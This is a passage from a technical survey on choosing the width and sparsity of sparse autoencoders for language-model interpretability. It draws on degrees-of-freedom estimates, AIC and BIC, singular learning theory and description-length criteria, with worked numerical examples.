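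No such formula exists for correlated predictors, but Tibshirani's simulations show the same pattern. In an example with 20 observations and ten predictors, subset selection with just under three nonzero coefficients had about nine degrees of freedom, while the lasso's degrees of freedom matched its number of nonzero coefficients. Degrees of freedom also increase with the number of candidates. Wang and colleagues fitted regression trees to 100 noisy points. A tree with a single split estimates only two averages, but it had 5.7 degrees of freedom when one variable was available for the split and 9.9 when ten were.

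### What L0 counts in an SAE

L0 is the right count per token for an exact L1 code, given a fixed dictionary, a fixed λ and linearly independent active atoms. An SAE's encoder doesn't compute that code, however, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that in general it can't. But an ordinary ReLU encoder has no jumps, so Stein's lemma still applies. If wⱼ is the encoder's weight vector for latent j and dⱼ is its atom, then with the trained weights held fixed,

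$$\mathrm{df} = E\sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_j^{\top}d_j$$

Some trainers initialize the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary, as Shi and colleagues describe. If the atoms have length 1, every product in the sum starts at 1, so the initial count is exactly L0. Training can change the products, but anyone with the weights can still compute the sum.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs don't shrink their active latents, and Gated SAEs, which Shi and colleagues also cover, aim to remove the shrinkage too. Removing it makes the size of each active latent more accurate. But shrinkage also offsets the degrees of freedom added by searching for which latents to activate, so L0 probably underestimates the effective degrees of freedom for all three designs.

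The size of the underestimate depends on the data. The earlier example of an SAE with 16,384 latents, 50 of them active on each token, had a noise variance of 0.2 and a cutoff of 1.8, which is four standard deviations of the noise along an atom. If we ignore the overlap between atoms and assume the true active values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, about 42 latents pass the cutoff, while Tibshirani's formula (without the term for negative values) gives about 59 degrees of freedom. About half of the extra 17 comes from active latents near the cutoff, and the rest comes from the thousands of inactive latents, each of which has a tiny chance of passing it.

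TopK can use far more than k degrees of freedom, because it must choose k latents even when none of them fits. Tibshirani cites a 1998 result by Ye that, for perpendicular predictors and pure-noise data, keeping the k largest coefficients uses as many degrees of freedom as the expected sum of their squares, divided by σ². In an overcomplete example, 16,384 atoms point in random directions in 768 dimensions, and we choose the 64 with the largest dot products with a pure-noise vector and fit their coefficients by least squares. By a rough calculation, this uses about 350 degrees of freedom instead of 64. Dividing the squared error by d − k, as in the REML correction, would then underestimate σ² by about 40%.

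Real activations have structure, so their effective degrees of freedom should be lower than in this extreme case. But the search adds more degrees of freedom when there are near-ties at the cutoff, like those Baker and Li found in their TopK SAE.

Some SAEs choose their latents greedily, by matching pursuit. Boosting also builds a fit in greedy steps. Hastie (2008), in *Comment*, found that treating the chosen boosting steps as fixed and taking the trace underestimated the degrees of freedom "quite dramatically" in both examples tested.

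The number of degrees of freedom used in selecting the active latents also depends on the dictionary's width. In the random-direction example, doubling the width at the same k raises the degrees of freedom from about 350 to about 370. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent. Its reconstruction x̂ changes one for one with x, so each token uses d degrees of freedom even though L0 is 1.

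All of these counts treat the dictionary and encoder as fixed, but training fits them to the same tokens. A dictionary of 16,384 unit-length atoms in 2,304 dimensions has about 38 million free parameters, or less than 0.005 per token over 8 billion training tokens. This is negligible compared with the count for the codes, but it could matter for latents that are active on only a few tokens. The number of fitted parameters may also be the wrong measure of degrees of freedom. *Degrees of freedom for off-the-grid sparse estimation* (2019), which studies sparse models with adjustable atoms, compares an error estimate based on the number of recovered parameters with one based on the derivative of the fit, and treats only the second as correct.

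### Degrees of freedom and complexity

Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, call the concept "a flawed metaphor". In their simplest example, the data are two numbers, each with a mean of 10,000 and noise of variance 1, and the model must set one of them to zero. Least squares keeps the larger, so a small change in the noise can move the fit from near (10,000, 0) to near (0, 10,000). Their simulation put the degrees of freedom at about 5,630, compared with two for a model that keeps both numbers.

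Less contrived cases show the same problem on a smaller scale. With 50 observations and 15 predictors, Janson and colleagues found a data set in which several subset sizes had more than 15 degrees of freedom, while the full model had exactly 15. They also proved that for any method that picks the closest point in a closed, non-convex set, the degrees of freedom grow without limit at some true mean as the noise shrinks.

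The reconstructions that a TopK SAE can produce form a non-convex set, since the average of two of them may need up to 2k latents. If two overlapping latents are almost tied at the cutoff, a tiny change in the activations can replace one with the other, and the effective degrees of freedom can become very large even though the dictionary is no more complex. This sensitivity is useful to know about because a latent that disappears after a tiny change is hard to interpret. But Janson and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to use the effective degrees of freedom as a penalty for model size.

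The classical definition also fails to distinguish between models that fit their training data perfectly. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that every such model has exactly n degrees of freedom, whether or not it predicts well. For SAEs, a dictionary that memorises N training vectors would get the same count, Nd, as any other dictionary that reconstructs them perfectly.

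Patil and colleagues instead define a model's degrees of freedom as the number of predictors at which ordinary least squares has the same gap between training error and error at new inputs. The result can't exceed n − 1, and it distinguishes between models that fit the training data equally well. Their measure is for models that predict a separate outcome, so an SAE would need an adapted version. The measure also requires σ², for which they suggest using the prediction error of the best available model.

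### Using the count without a noise variance

Mallows' Cp multiplies the degrees of freedom by the noise variance σ², which statisticians can often estimate. For example, *Out-of-sample error estimate for robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2020) gives consistent estimates of the noise level when the errors are independent and have equal variance. SAE errors come from lack of fit, so they probably don't meet these conditions. Activations also have no measurement noise, so there is no fresh draw y′ to predict. Held-out tokens don't provide one, because the encoder takes each new token's activation as input before reconstructing it.

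Even so, one can measure the degrees of freedom by adding noise of known variance. With the SAE's weights frozen, add a Gaussian vector e with variance τ² per coordinate to an activation vector x, and average

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,e^{\top}\hat x(x+e)$$

over many draws of e. This is Efron's covariance with τ² in place of σ². It requires only forward passes and works for TopK and JumpReLU, where the derivative alone misses the jumps. Stein's lemma doesn't cover hard thresholding, which jumps at the cutoff, but Deledalle, Peyré and Fadili (2013), in *Stein COnsistent Risk Estimator (SCORE) for hard thresholding*, construct an estimate of its degrees of freedom that is biased but, under a mild condition, becomes accurate in large samples. *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (2016) provides the theory for a wider class of fits with jumps. Because the answer for such fits depends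 on τ, one should report it at several noise levels.

The measured count would allow fairer comparisons between types of SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) criticises the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity. On these plots, a TopK SAE may beat an L1 SAE at equal L0 partly because it has more freedom in fitting each token, even if its atoms are no better. Tibshirani and Taylor suggest tuning methods to the same degrees of freedom before comparing them, which requires no estimate of the noise variance if one adds the noise oneself.

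GCV also does not use σ², and *Compressed and Penalized Linear Regression* (2017) recommends it for that reason. For an SAE, the score would be the squared error divided by (1 − df/d)², where df is the count per token. Unlike the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, this score can have a minimum. Applying that law to a dictionary of 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, with one degree of freedom per active latent, gives the lowest score at a k of about 130. With three degrees of freedom per active latent, the best k falls to about 45. These values are only illustrative, because the law comes from another model and GCV treats the errors in different coordinates as independent. But they show that an error in the count causes an almost proportional error in the chosen sparsity.

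## Information criteria and description length

GCV turns a count of degrees of freedom into a score that can have a minimum. AIC and BIC do this more directly, by adding a penalty for the number of fitted parameters p to the misfit:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ln\hat L + 2p, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln\hat L + p\ln n$$

Here L̂ is the model's maximum likelihood on n samples, and a lower score is better. Halving both formulas expresses them in nats, so the penalty per parameter is 1 nat for AIC and ½ ln n nats for BIC. BIC's penalty is larger when n is at least 8.

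Hirotugu Akaike designed AIC in the 1970s to estimate how well a fitted model predicts new data. On average, fitting p useless parameters raises the log-likelihood of the training data by p/2 and lowers that of an equally large new dataset by p/2, so AIC subtracts p from the training log-likelihood. Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 as an approximation to the evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. As the number of data points n grows, the range of values that fit well shrinks like 1/√n for each parameter, so the log of this average falls by ½ ln n per parameter relative to the best fit. If one of the candidate models is true, BIC selects it once n is large enough, whereas AIC still adds a single useless parameter about 16% of the time, however large n is.

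### Marginal and conditional AIC

In a mixed model, p could count only the fixed effects and variances, or the random effects as well. Florin Vaida and Suzette Blanchard argued in 2005 that the choice depends on the prediction target. For new groups, such as new schools, the marginal AIC uses the likelihood averaged over the random effects and counts only fixed effects and variances. For new data from the same groups, the conditional AIC uses the likelihood at the predicted random effects and counts their effective degrees of freedom.

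Sonja Greven and Thomas Kneib showed in 2010 that the usual conditional AIC has a serious flaw, which the single atom with Gaussian codes illustrates. As before, let r be the average squared component of the data along the atom, divided by the noise variance. If r is above 1, the best code variance leaves a misfit of 1/(2r) nats per sample and uses 1 − 1/r degrees of freedom. Without the atom, the misfit is r/2. The atom's advantage is therefore

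$$\frac r2-\left[\frac1{2r}+1-\frac1r\right]=\frac{(r-1)^2}{2r}$$

This is positive whenever r exceeds 1, so the conditional AIC keeps every atom whose estimated code variance isn't exactly zero. In pure noise, it therefore keeps an atom about half the time. The error comes from treating the code variance as known. Accounting for its estimation adds 2/r degrees of freedom in total, and the atom is then kept in only about 8% of pure-noise data sets, the same as under the marginal AIC.

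The marginal version is more relevant for an SAE because researchers want a dictionary that works on new tokens. But it needs a likelihood averaged over codes, which reconstruction error doesn't provide.

### An atom fitted to pure noise

In that example the atom's direction was fixed in advance, but an SAE searches for its directions. Suppose the data are 10,000 samples of pure noise in 100 dimensions, with a known variance of 1. The best spurious atom points along the direction in which the sample happens to vary most. Random matrix theory puts the variance there at about (1 + √(100/10,000))², or 1.21. By the gain formula for one atom, that improves the log-likelihood by

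$$10{,}000\times\tfrac12\,(0.21-\ln 1.21)\approx 97\ \text{nats}$$

The atom has 100 parameters, 99 for its direction and one for the code variance. AIC's penalty is 100 nats, so AIC narrowly rejects the atom, and sampling noise would make it accept the atom in fewer than one data set in ten. BIC's penalty is 50 ln 10,000, or about 460 nats, so BIC rejects the atom easily.

AIC's margin is narrow because its penalty is too small for this atom. A hundred ordinary useless parameters would improve the fit by about 50 nats, but this atom improves it by about 97 because the fit could search every direction. On 10,000 new samples, the same atom would worsen the fit by about 85 nats. An unbiased penalty would therefore be about 97 + 85 = 182 nats, and AIC's is little more than half of that.

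### Doubling the width of an SAE

Suppose an SAE with 32,768 latents, 200 of them active per token, is trained on 500 million tokens of 2,304-dimensional activations. Doubling its width adds 32,768 × 2,304 decoder weights, or about 75 million. BIC's penalty for each weight is ½ ln(500 million), or about 10 nats. The total penalty is 756 million nats, which is only about 1.5 nats per token.

If the reconstruction errors are independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate, reducing that variance from σ² to σ′² raises the log-likelihood per token by

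$$\frac{2304}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2}$$

A 0.13% fall in residual variance is enough to offset BIC's penalty. Counting the encoder weights as well would raise the threshold to 0.26%. Under AIC, it would be only 0.013%.

BIC would favor adding a latent that hardly ever fires if it removed enough error when it did. The penalty for one latent is about 23,000 nats, and removing the whole residual from an average token improves the log-likelihood by 1,152 nats. After subtracting about 17 nats per token to encode that the latent is active, the gain would outweigh the penalty if the latent did this for just 21 of 500 million tokens, such as one token in each of 21 copies of the same boilerplate sentence.

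Most of the description length that a wide dictionary adds comes from specifying which latents are active. As with BeFOND, doubling the width adds about ln 2 nats for each active latent if all latents fire equally often, or 139 nats per token here. To offset this, the residual variance must fall by about 11%, roughly 90 times the fall that BIC requires. The table compares the required fall at several values of L0 with the fall that the scaling law of Gao and colleagues predicts for this doubling.

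| L0 | Extra cost of the codes, in nats per token | Fall in residual variance needed | Fall predicted by the scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 69 | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 139 | 11.3% | 8.2% |

By this estimate, doubling the width is worthwhile at an L0 of 50 or 100 but not at 200. Under BIC's penalty alone, it would be worthwhile in all three cases.

These numbers rest on strong assumptions. The law describes GPT-4 activations, and the calculation holds L0 fixed, although a wider dictionary might need fewer active latents. Correlated errors would reduce the benefit of each fall in variance, so the required falls would be larger. However, real latents fire at very different rates, and a code that exploits this is shorter. New latents that never fire would not lengthen it. None of these effects is large enough to close a 90-fold gap, so the width is limited mainly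 by counting codes and hardly at all by counting parameters.

BIC computed from an SAE's mean squared error omits the most important term, the description length of the codes. Treating the codes as extra parameters wouldn't fix this, because BIC's derivation assumes a fixed number of parameters, and the number of codes grows with every token.

### Dead and duplicate latents

BIC's derivation also requires the likelihood to have a well-defined peak that narrows in every direction as data accumulate. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, is positive definite. Models that fail either condition are singular, including neural networks, mixtures and most models with hidden variables.

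A dictionary is singular in several ways. If a latent never fires, its atom can point anywhere without changing the distribution of the activations. If two latents have the same atom and always fire together, any split of the total between them gives the same reconstruction. The likelihood is flat along these directions, however much data there is. Relabelling the m latents also creates m! equally good peaks, but this is less of a problem. For 32,768 latents, it changes the log evidence by only about 308,000 nats, compared with a BIC penalty of 756 million.

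For singular models, Watanabe showed that the negative log evidence grows as

$$-\ln p(X) \approx -\ln p(X\mid w_0) + c\,\ln n$$

where w₀ is a best possible parameter setting and c is a number called the real log canonical threshold. It describes how much of the parameter space fits almost perfectly. The volume of settings within a small distance ε of the best distribution (measured by KL divergence) shrinks roughly like ε to the power c. In a regular model with p parameters, c is p/2, which gives BIC. For a small neural network with three parameters, Watanabe calculates c = 3/4, half of BIC's value.

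The same method applies to the noise example. Let w be the atom multiplied by the standard deviation of its code. If the data are pure noise, the KL divergence grows like the fourth power of w's length instead of the square, so the volume shrinks like ε to the power 100/4. The correct coefficient is then 25, and the leading part of the penalty is 230 nats instead of 460. In this example, AIC's penalty is too small for its purpose and BIC's is too large.

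BIC and the true evidence differ much more for dead latents. Suppose each latent's firing probability is a parameter with a smooth prior. When that probability is zero, the latent's other 2,304 parameters have no effect, so a useless latent raises c by at most ½. With 500 million tokens, this should lower the log evidence by no more than about 10 nats, whereas BIC's penalty is 23,000. Dead latents therefore have almost no effect on the true evidence. As the width grows past what the data support, the evidence levels off and falls very slowly, so the best width is hard to locate.

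The coefficient c depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Watanabe's widely applicable BIC (WBIC) gets around this by averaging the misfit over a flattened posterior:

$$\mathrm{WBIC} = E_w\big[-\ln p(X\mid w)\big], \qquad w \sim \text{density} \propto p(w)\,p(X\mid w)^{1/\ln n}$$

Here p(w) is the prior. WBIC has the same leading terms as the negative log evidence, and in regular models it agrees with BIC. It needs samples at only one setting of the exponent, while the annealed importance sampling that Berkes and colleagues used needed 300 settings. For 500 million tokens, the WBIC exponent is 0.05.

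The alternative is singular BIC, which Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer published in 2017. For each model, it covers the cases where a smaller model is true, uses the known or bounded value of c for each case, and weights the cases by how well they fit. *Discussion of "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"* (Friel, McKeone and Oates, 2016) compares it with WBIC. WBIC doesn't need mathematical results about c, but it requires an explicit prior and can be sensitive to it. WBIC did worse than singular BIC at choosing the rank of a matrix, and it tended to overestimate the evidence for Gaussian mixtures, especially with few data. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) proposes another criterion meant to be more stable than either. WAIC is the counterpart of AIC for prediction, and *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) relates it to WBIC.

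Using WBIC for an SAE would mean sampling dictionaries with tens of millions of entries and averaging over the codes for each. Watanabe's proof also may not cover SAEs. It requires a condition that holds if the true distribution belongs to the model family or if the model is regular, but generally fails otherwise. SAEs meet neither criterion, because real activations don't follow any SAE's probability model exactly and the model is singular.

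Even a perfect correction would do little to limit the dictionary width, because it makes the parameter penalty smaller than BIC's, which already hardly matters at this scale.

### Measuring a dictionary in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures both the codes and the dictionary in bits. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P, so any probability model can serve as a compression scheme. Under MDL, the best model gives the shortest total message, including the description of the model itself. This leads to the same penalty as BIC, because n samples determine a parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, and writing it down that precisely takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

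Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied this to image patches. Their message has three parts:

$$L = L(\text{errors}\mid \text{codes}, D) + L(\text{codes}\mid D) + L(D)$$

The code for a patch gives the number of active atoms, then which ones, then their signs and sizes. Identifying the γ active atoms among the m takes log₂ C(m, γ) bits, where C(m, γ) is the number of possible sets. The error model combines Gaussian noise with a heavier-tailed part for structure the dictionary has missed, which suits SAEs better than Gaussian noise alone. The dictionary takes about ½ log₂ n bits per entry, plus a term that favours smooth atoms. An earlier version, *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (2010), used log₂ n bits per entry, about twice what its own precision required.

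This message length sets both the sparsity and the width. For each patch, an algorithm repeatedly makes the change to a single coefficient that shortens the message most, and stops when no such change shortens it, so the number of active atoms can differ between patches. To choose the width, Ramírez and Sapiro either added atoms one at a time until the message stopped getting shorter, or started with a large dictionary and pruned the least-used atoms.

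On a standard photograph of boats, which takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed, the different searches chose very different widths:

| Search | Atoms | Bits per pixel | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a large dictionary | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 |
| Adding atoms, with full training after each | 34 | 5.19 | 800 |
| Adding atoms, with brief training after each | 20 | 5.22 | 150 |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, but its message is less than 2% shorter. One dictionary did have the shortest description length, but the width a single search returned depended mostly on where the search started and when it stopped. When Ramírez and Sapiro pruned a dictionary for a whole database of photographs, 250 of the initial 256 atoms remained, so that width may also reflect the starting point.

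### Description length for SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought the principle to SAEs. They imagine sending each activation vector to someone who already has the decoder. If B is the number of bits for each active value and m is the width, the message for one token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 m)\ \text{bits}$$

Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same reconstruction error then usually requires a wider dictionary, and it takes more bits to identify each active latent in a wider dictionary. The message can therefore be shortest at an intermediate width.

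Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2 activations, which have 768 dimensions. At 7 bits per value, a public SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, a one-hot dictionary with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

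The one-hot figure is wrong. Naming one of 50,257¹²⁸ atoms takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. After a reader failed to reproduce the published number, the explanation was that 1,999 had been multiplied by the 7 bits for the value, but the formula adds those bits, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest message, but one-hot coding now takes fewer bits than sending the activations directly, and the SAE's advantage over it shrinks from a factor of ten to 1.4. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the order of the active latents doesn't matter and a code that ignores it needs only about 1,100 bits. The comparison also favours the SAE because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives lose nothing.

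The bigger problem is that the formula omits the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because they become negligible for a fixed dictionary as the data grow, but the memorising dictionary grows with the data. With one atom for each of a billion training tokens, the formula gives only 37 bits per token. Describing the atoms adds 5,376 bits per token, so the SAE's message is again shorter.

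The text itself is an even shorter description of the activations. Activations are a fixed function of the text, so someone who has GPT-2 could reproduce them exactly from the text, which takes at most 15.6 bits per token to send. But the text doesn't explain the activations, so brevity is useful only for comparing descriptions of a suitable form. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require "independent additivity", meaning that one can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. This requirement allows a linear decoder but rules out sending the text.

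Their procedure for choosing an SAE has five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable reconstruction error, or the largest acceptable harm to the language model's predictions.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities that all meet this tolerance.
3. Round the active values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. For each latent, compute the entropy of its rounded values, including the zeros, and add these up. The entropy is the average number of bits an ideal code would need.
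5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They tested it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with BatchTopK SAEs that all reached a test error of 0.0150. The message was shortest at an intermediate width, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments and points, while wider ones with a low L0 learned almost complete digits. The message began to lengthen at about the width where dead latents became more common, though Ayonrinde and colleagues didn't test this systematically.

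This is a success, because whole-digit latents would have looked better on a plot of L0 against error. But the evidence that the chosen latents are better is visual, and the images are far simpler than a language model's activations.

### SAEs with different errors

The procedure compares only SAEs that reconstruct equally well. Training many SAEs to the same error takes a lot of compute, and someone still has to choose that error. A lower error could lead to a different width, and the method includes no criterion for choosing it.

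Part of the answer is to include the errors in the message, as Ramírez and Sapiro had done. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this for neural networks. They study block-sparse models, in which each unit is a block of b directions that switch on together. With k of G blocks active and N tokens, the bits per token are

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(\text{values}) + L(\text{residual}) + \frac{L(D)}{N}$$

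Each message has to describe the activation to within a fixed distortion δ. A component with variance v, in either the values or the residual, takes about ½ log₂(v/δ) bits if v is well above δ and almost none if it is below. An SAE that reconstructs poorly leaves a larger residual, which takes more bits to encode, so one can use description length to compare SAEs with different reconstruction errors.

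The user still has to choose the tolerance δ, but can set it by measuring how much variance can be lost before performance on a task drops. Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 and measured how well simple classifiers still worked on them. Performance at labelling and segmenting images hardly dropped until about 20% of the variance was gone, while for depth estimation the limit was only about 10%.

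They trained 288 models with widths from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and between 8 and 64 active blocks. Reconstruction improved with every increase in width, active blocks or block size, so it couldn't be used to choose between the models. The description was usually shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Identifying the active units took up the largest part of the description. For example, choosing 32 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks takes about 298 bits, while choosing 96 of 24,576 separate latents, which gives the same number of active directions, takes about 902.

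Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any exact block size. They used description length to study block size, not to recommend a width or a number of active blocks. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) also used description length only for block size, which led to blocks of four dimensions. It used 1,024 blocks to match the size of a comparison SAE, and 64 active blocks to balance reconstruction against sparsity.

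### When the shortest code mixes concepts

A short description can misrepresent a network's features, as in the example of pigs and mammals. Suppose instead that the network represents two on-off features, A and B, each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE could give each its own latent, or split them into three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both", which always lowers L0.

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that description length is less likely to favor an extra latent for the combination of A and B. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. Two latents then take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954, so the code that matches the network's separate representations of A and B is slightly shorter. But if A and B occur together on 5% of tokens, the three latents take only 0.859 bits. The shorter code then includes a latent for the combination, even though the network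 still represents A and B separately.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this conflict in general. They prove that requiring each latent to match a single concept can never improve the best achievable combination of L0 and error, and makes it worse whenever the best SAE mixes concepts. In their simplest model, concepts are perpendicular, have length 1 and are either on or off. A latent that matches one concept then removes one unit of squared error each time it fires, while a latent for two concepts that occur together removes two. With few latents allowed, mixing is therefore more efficient, and its advantage grows the more often concepts occur together.

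In an experiment with 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, stronger pressure towards single-concept latents likewise led to higher error or more active latents. These results are based on counts of active latents rather than bits, and on a simple assumed form for the data. But words and ideas often occur together in real text, so the shortest description of a language model's activations will probably contain some mixed latents.

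### Penalising each atom once

Comparing description lengths requires training many SAEs. Another approach is to put a penalty on the dictionary's size into the training loss. An L1 penalty doesn't do this, since an atom that fires once in the whole data set adds almost nothing to it. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, add a penalty on each atom's largest value:

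$$\sum_n \|x_n - Dz_n\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{n,j} z_{nj} + \lambda_2\sum_j \max_n z_{nj}$$

Here zₙⱼ is the value of atom j on sample n, and it lies between 0 and 1. The last term is the same whether an atom reaches its maximum once or a thousand times, so training tends to drop atoms that help with only a few samples. Zhao and colleagues interpret the last term as the description length of the model and the other two as the description length of the data.

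They also derive the penalties from a prior. If the values follow a Beta(1, β) distribution, λ₁ is approximately β − 1, and they set λ₂ to 1. A follow-up, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Li, 2026), estimates β during a short warm-up run, so the user doesn't have to tune the penalties. On small image patches, the formula gave λ₁ = 1.31 and λ₂ = 1.00, while the best values in a grid search were 1.33 and 1.01. The 2025 study reports that fewer than a tenth of the 128 available atoms were used. Removing the penalty on the largest values raised the typical error on one image collection from 0.099 to 0.112.

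Zhao and colleagues make the most direct attempt to learn the number of atoms and the sparsity in a single run, but their derivation has a weak step. Taken literally, their prior puts a hard cap on each atom's largest value. They replace the cap with a penalty proportional to that value because it is easier to optimise, so setting the penalty's weight λ₂ to 1 is a convention that happened to work on the patches they tested.

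The method also scales badly with sample size. Since no value exceeds 1, an atom's penalty is never more than 1, however many samples there are. For the 64-pixel patches in these experiments, AIC's penalty would be 64 nats per atom and BIC's, with 20,000 patches, about 317. The follow-up counts an atom as active if its largest value passes a threshold, but in a large enough sample even a rarely useful atom will have one high value. With 20,000 patches, the threshold would have to be about 0.99 to exclude half of the atoms under the fitted Beta distribution. With 500 million tokens, it would have to be above 0.9998, so an atom's largest value would be almost no help in judging how useful the atom is.

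## Is there a correct sparsity?

A researcher could pick an L0 using AIC, description length or the marginal likelihood, all of which weigh misfit against complexity. The choice would mean more if there were a correct L0 to compare it with. If a network builds its activations by adding up distinct features, a natural candidate is the average number of features active per token, called the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE with any other L0 learns wrong directions, and that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

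### Fifty known features

Their main evidence comes from synthetic activations, where the features are known. The larger of their two toy models has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features differ in how often they are active, their activity is randomly correlated, and on average 11 are active at once. Each activation vector is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by a strength, with no added noise.

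A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for common features were the worst.

The smaller model shows how the mixing works. It has five features, each active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is correlated with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. Training then added some of feature 0 to the other four latents if the correlation was positive, and subtracted some if it was negative. With an L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

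Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so negative mixing could be common. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a model with that latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the trained SAE, which had an L0 of 5 and had learned the wrong features, with an SAE they built from the true features and gave the same L0. On 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct one had 4.88. The trained SAE's lower error indicates that it did not simply get stuck during training.

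An example with two perpendicular features, A and B, shows why. Suppose A occurs alone on 40% of samples, A and B occur together on another 40%, and both always have strength 1. Only one latent may be active at a time. With one latent for A and one for B, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. Changing A's latent to a 60:40 mixture of A and B lowers the error to 0.154. Leaving A's latent unchanged and replacing B's with one halfway between A and B removes the error entirely, because the SAE can use A's latent when A is alone and the halfway latent when both are present.

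Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK SAEs without offsets whose encoder and decoder share weights. Start from the correct dictionary, and tilt the atom for feature i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. Let E be the event that latent i is active and feature j is present, but the limit of k leaves latent j out. If mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features, the expected squared error changes by about

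$$-2\varepsilon\,P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid E]$$

The tilt also adds error when latent i is active without feature j, but only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the expected error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the expected error, and more training data would not change that.

The proof requires only that the two features sometimes occur together. But in the five-feature model, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign, which the formula can't produce because strengths are positive. The offset b_pre, which the proof leaves out, probably explains this. Training can use the offset to supply the average amount of what the SAE omits. Tilting atom i towards feature j then helps only if the SAE omits more of j than average when latent i is active, and tilting it away from j helps if the SAE omits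 less.

The theorem also raises a problem for TopK that the experiments did not test. It applies whenever any sample has more than k active features. The true L0 is an average, so a TopK SAE with k set to that average still has to leave features out of many samples. BatchTopK can avoid this because the number of active latents can vary between samples in a batch. TopK would need a k as high as the largest number of features that ever occur together, and the SAE would then have spare latents to fill on tokens with fewer active features.

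Starting with too low an L0 also causes errors that remain after L0 is raised. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 over 25,000 training steps and held it there for another 5,000, but many latents were still wrong at the end. When they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 on the same schedule, the SAE learned the correct features. When adjusting L0 during training, it is therefore better to start too high than too low.

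### What this means for selection rules

At a fixed L0 that is too low, any rule that rewards reconstruction prefers the wrong dictionary. The two dictionaries with an L0 of 5 have the same width and number of parameters, so AIC and BIC give them the same penalty and choose by error. If the errors were Gaussian with equal variance in all 100 coordinates, the wrong dictionary's advantage would be

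$$\frac{100}{2}\ln\frac{4.88}{2.73}\approx 29\ \text{nats per sample}$$

Testing on held-out samples gives the same ranking, because the wrong dictionary really does predict them better under that limit.

A rule that compares different values of L0 could still succeed in the toy model. The toy model has no noise, so the error should fall almost to zero at an L0 of 11, and using more latents would add complexity without improving the fit. No value of L0 stands out in this way for real activations, because the error in the scaling law of Gao and colleagues falls smoothly as k rises.

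### Estimating sparsity along with the dictionary

The marginal likelihood doesn't require a fixed limit on the number of active latents if the prior is spike-and-slab. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012) recommends this prior because it separates how often a latent is active from how large it is when active.

Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012), in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, gave each latent j its own probability πⱼ of being active and estimated it from the data. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first calculates how probable each combination of active latents is for each data point. It then updates the dictionary and the noise, and sets

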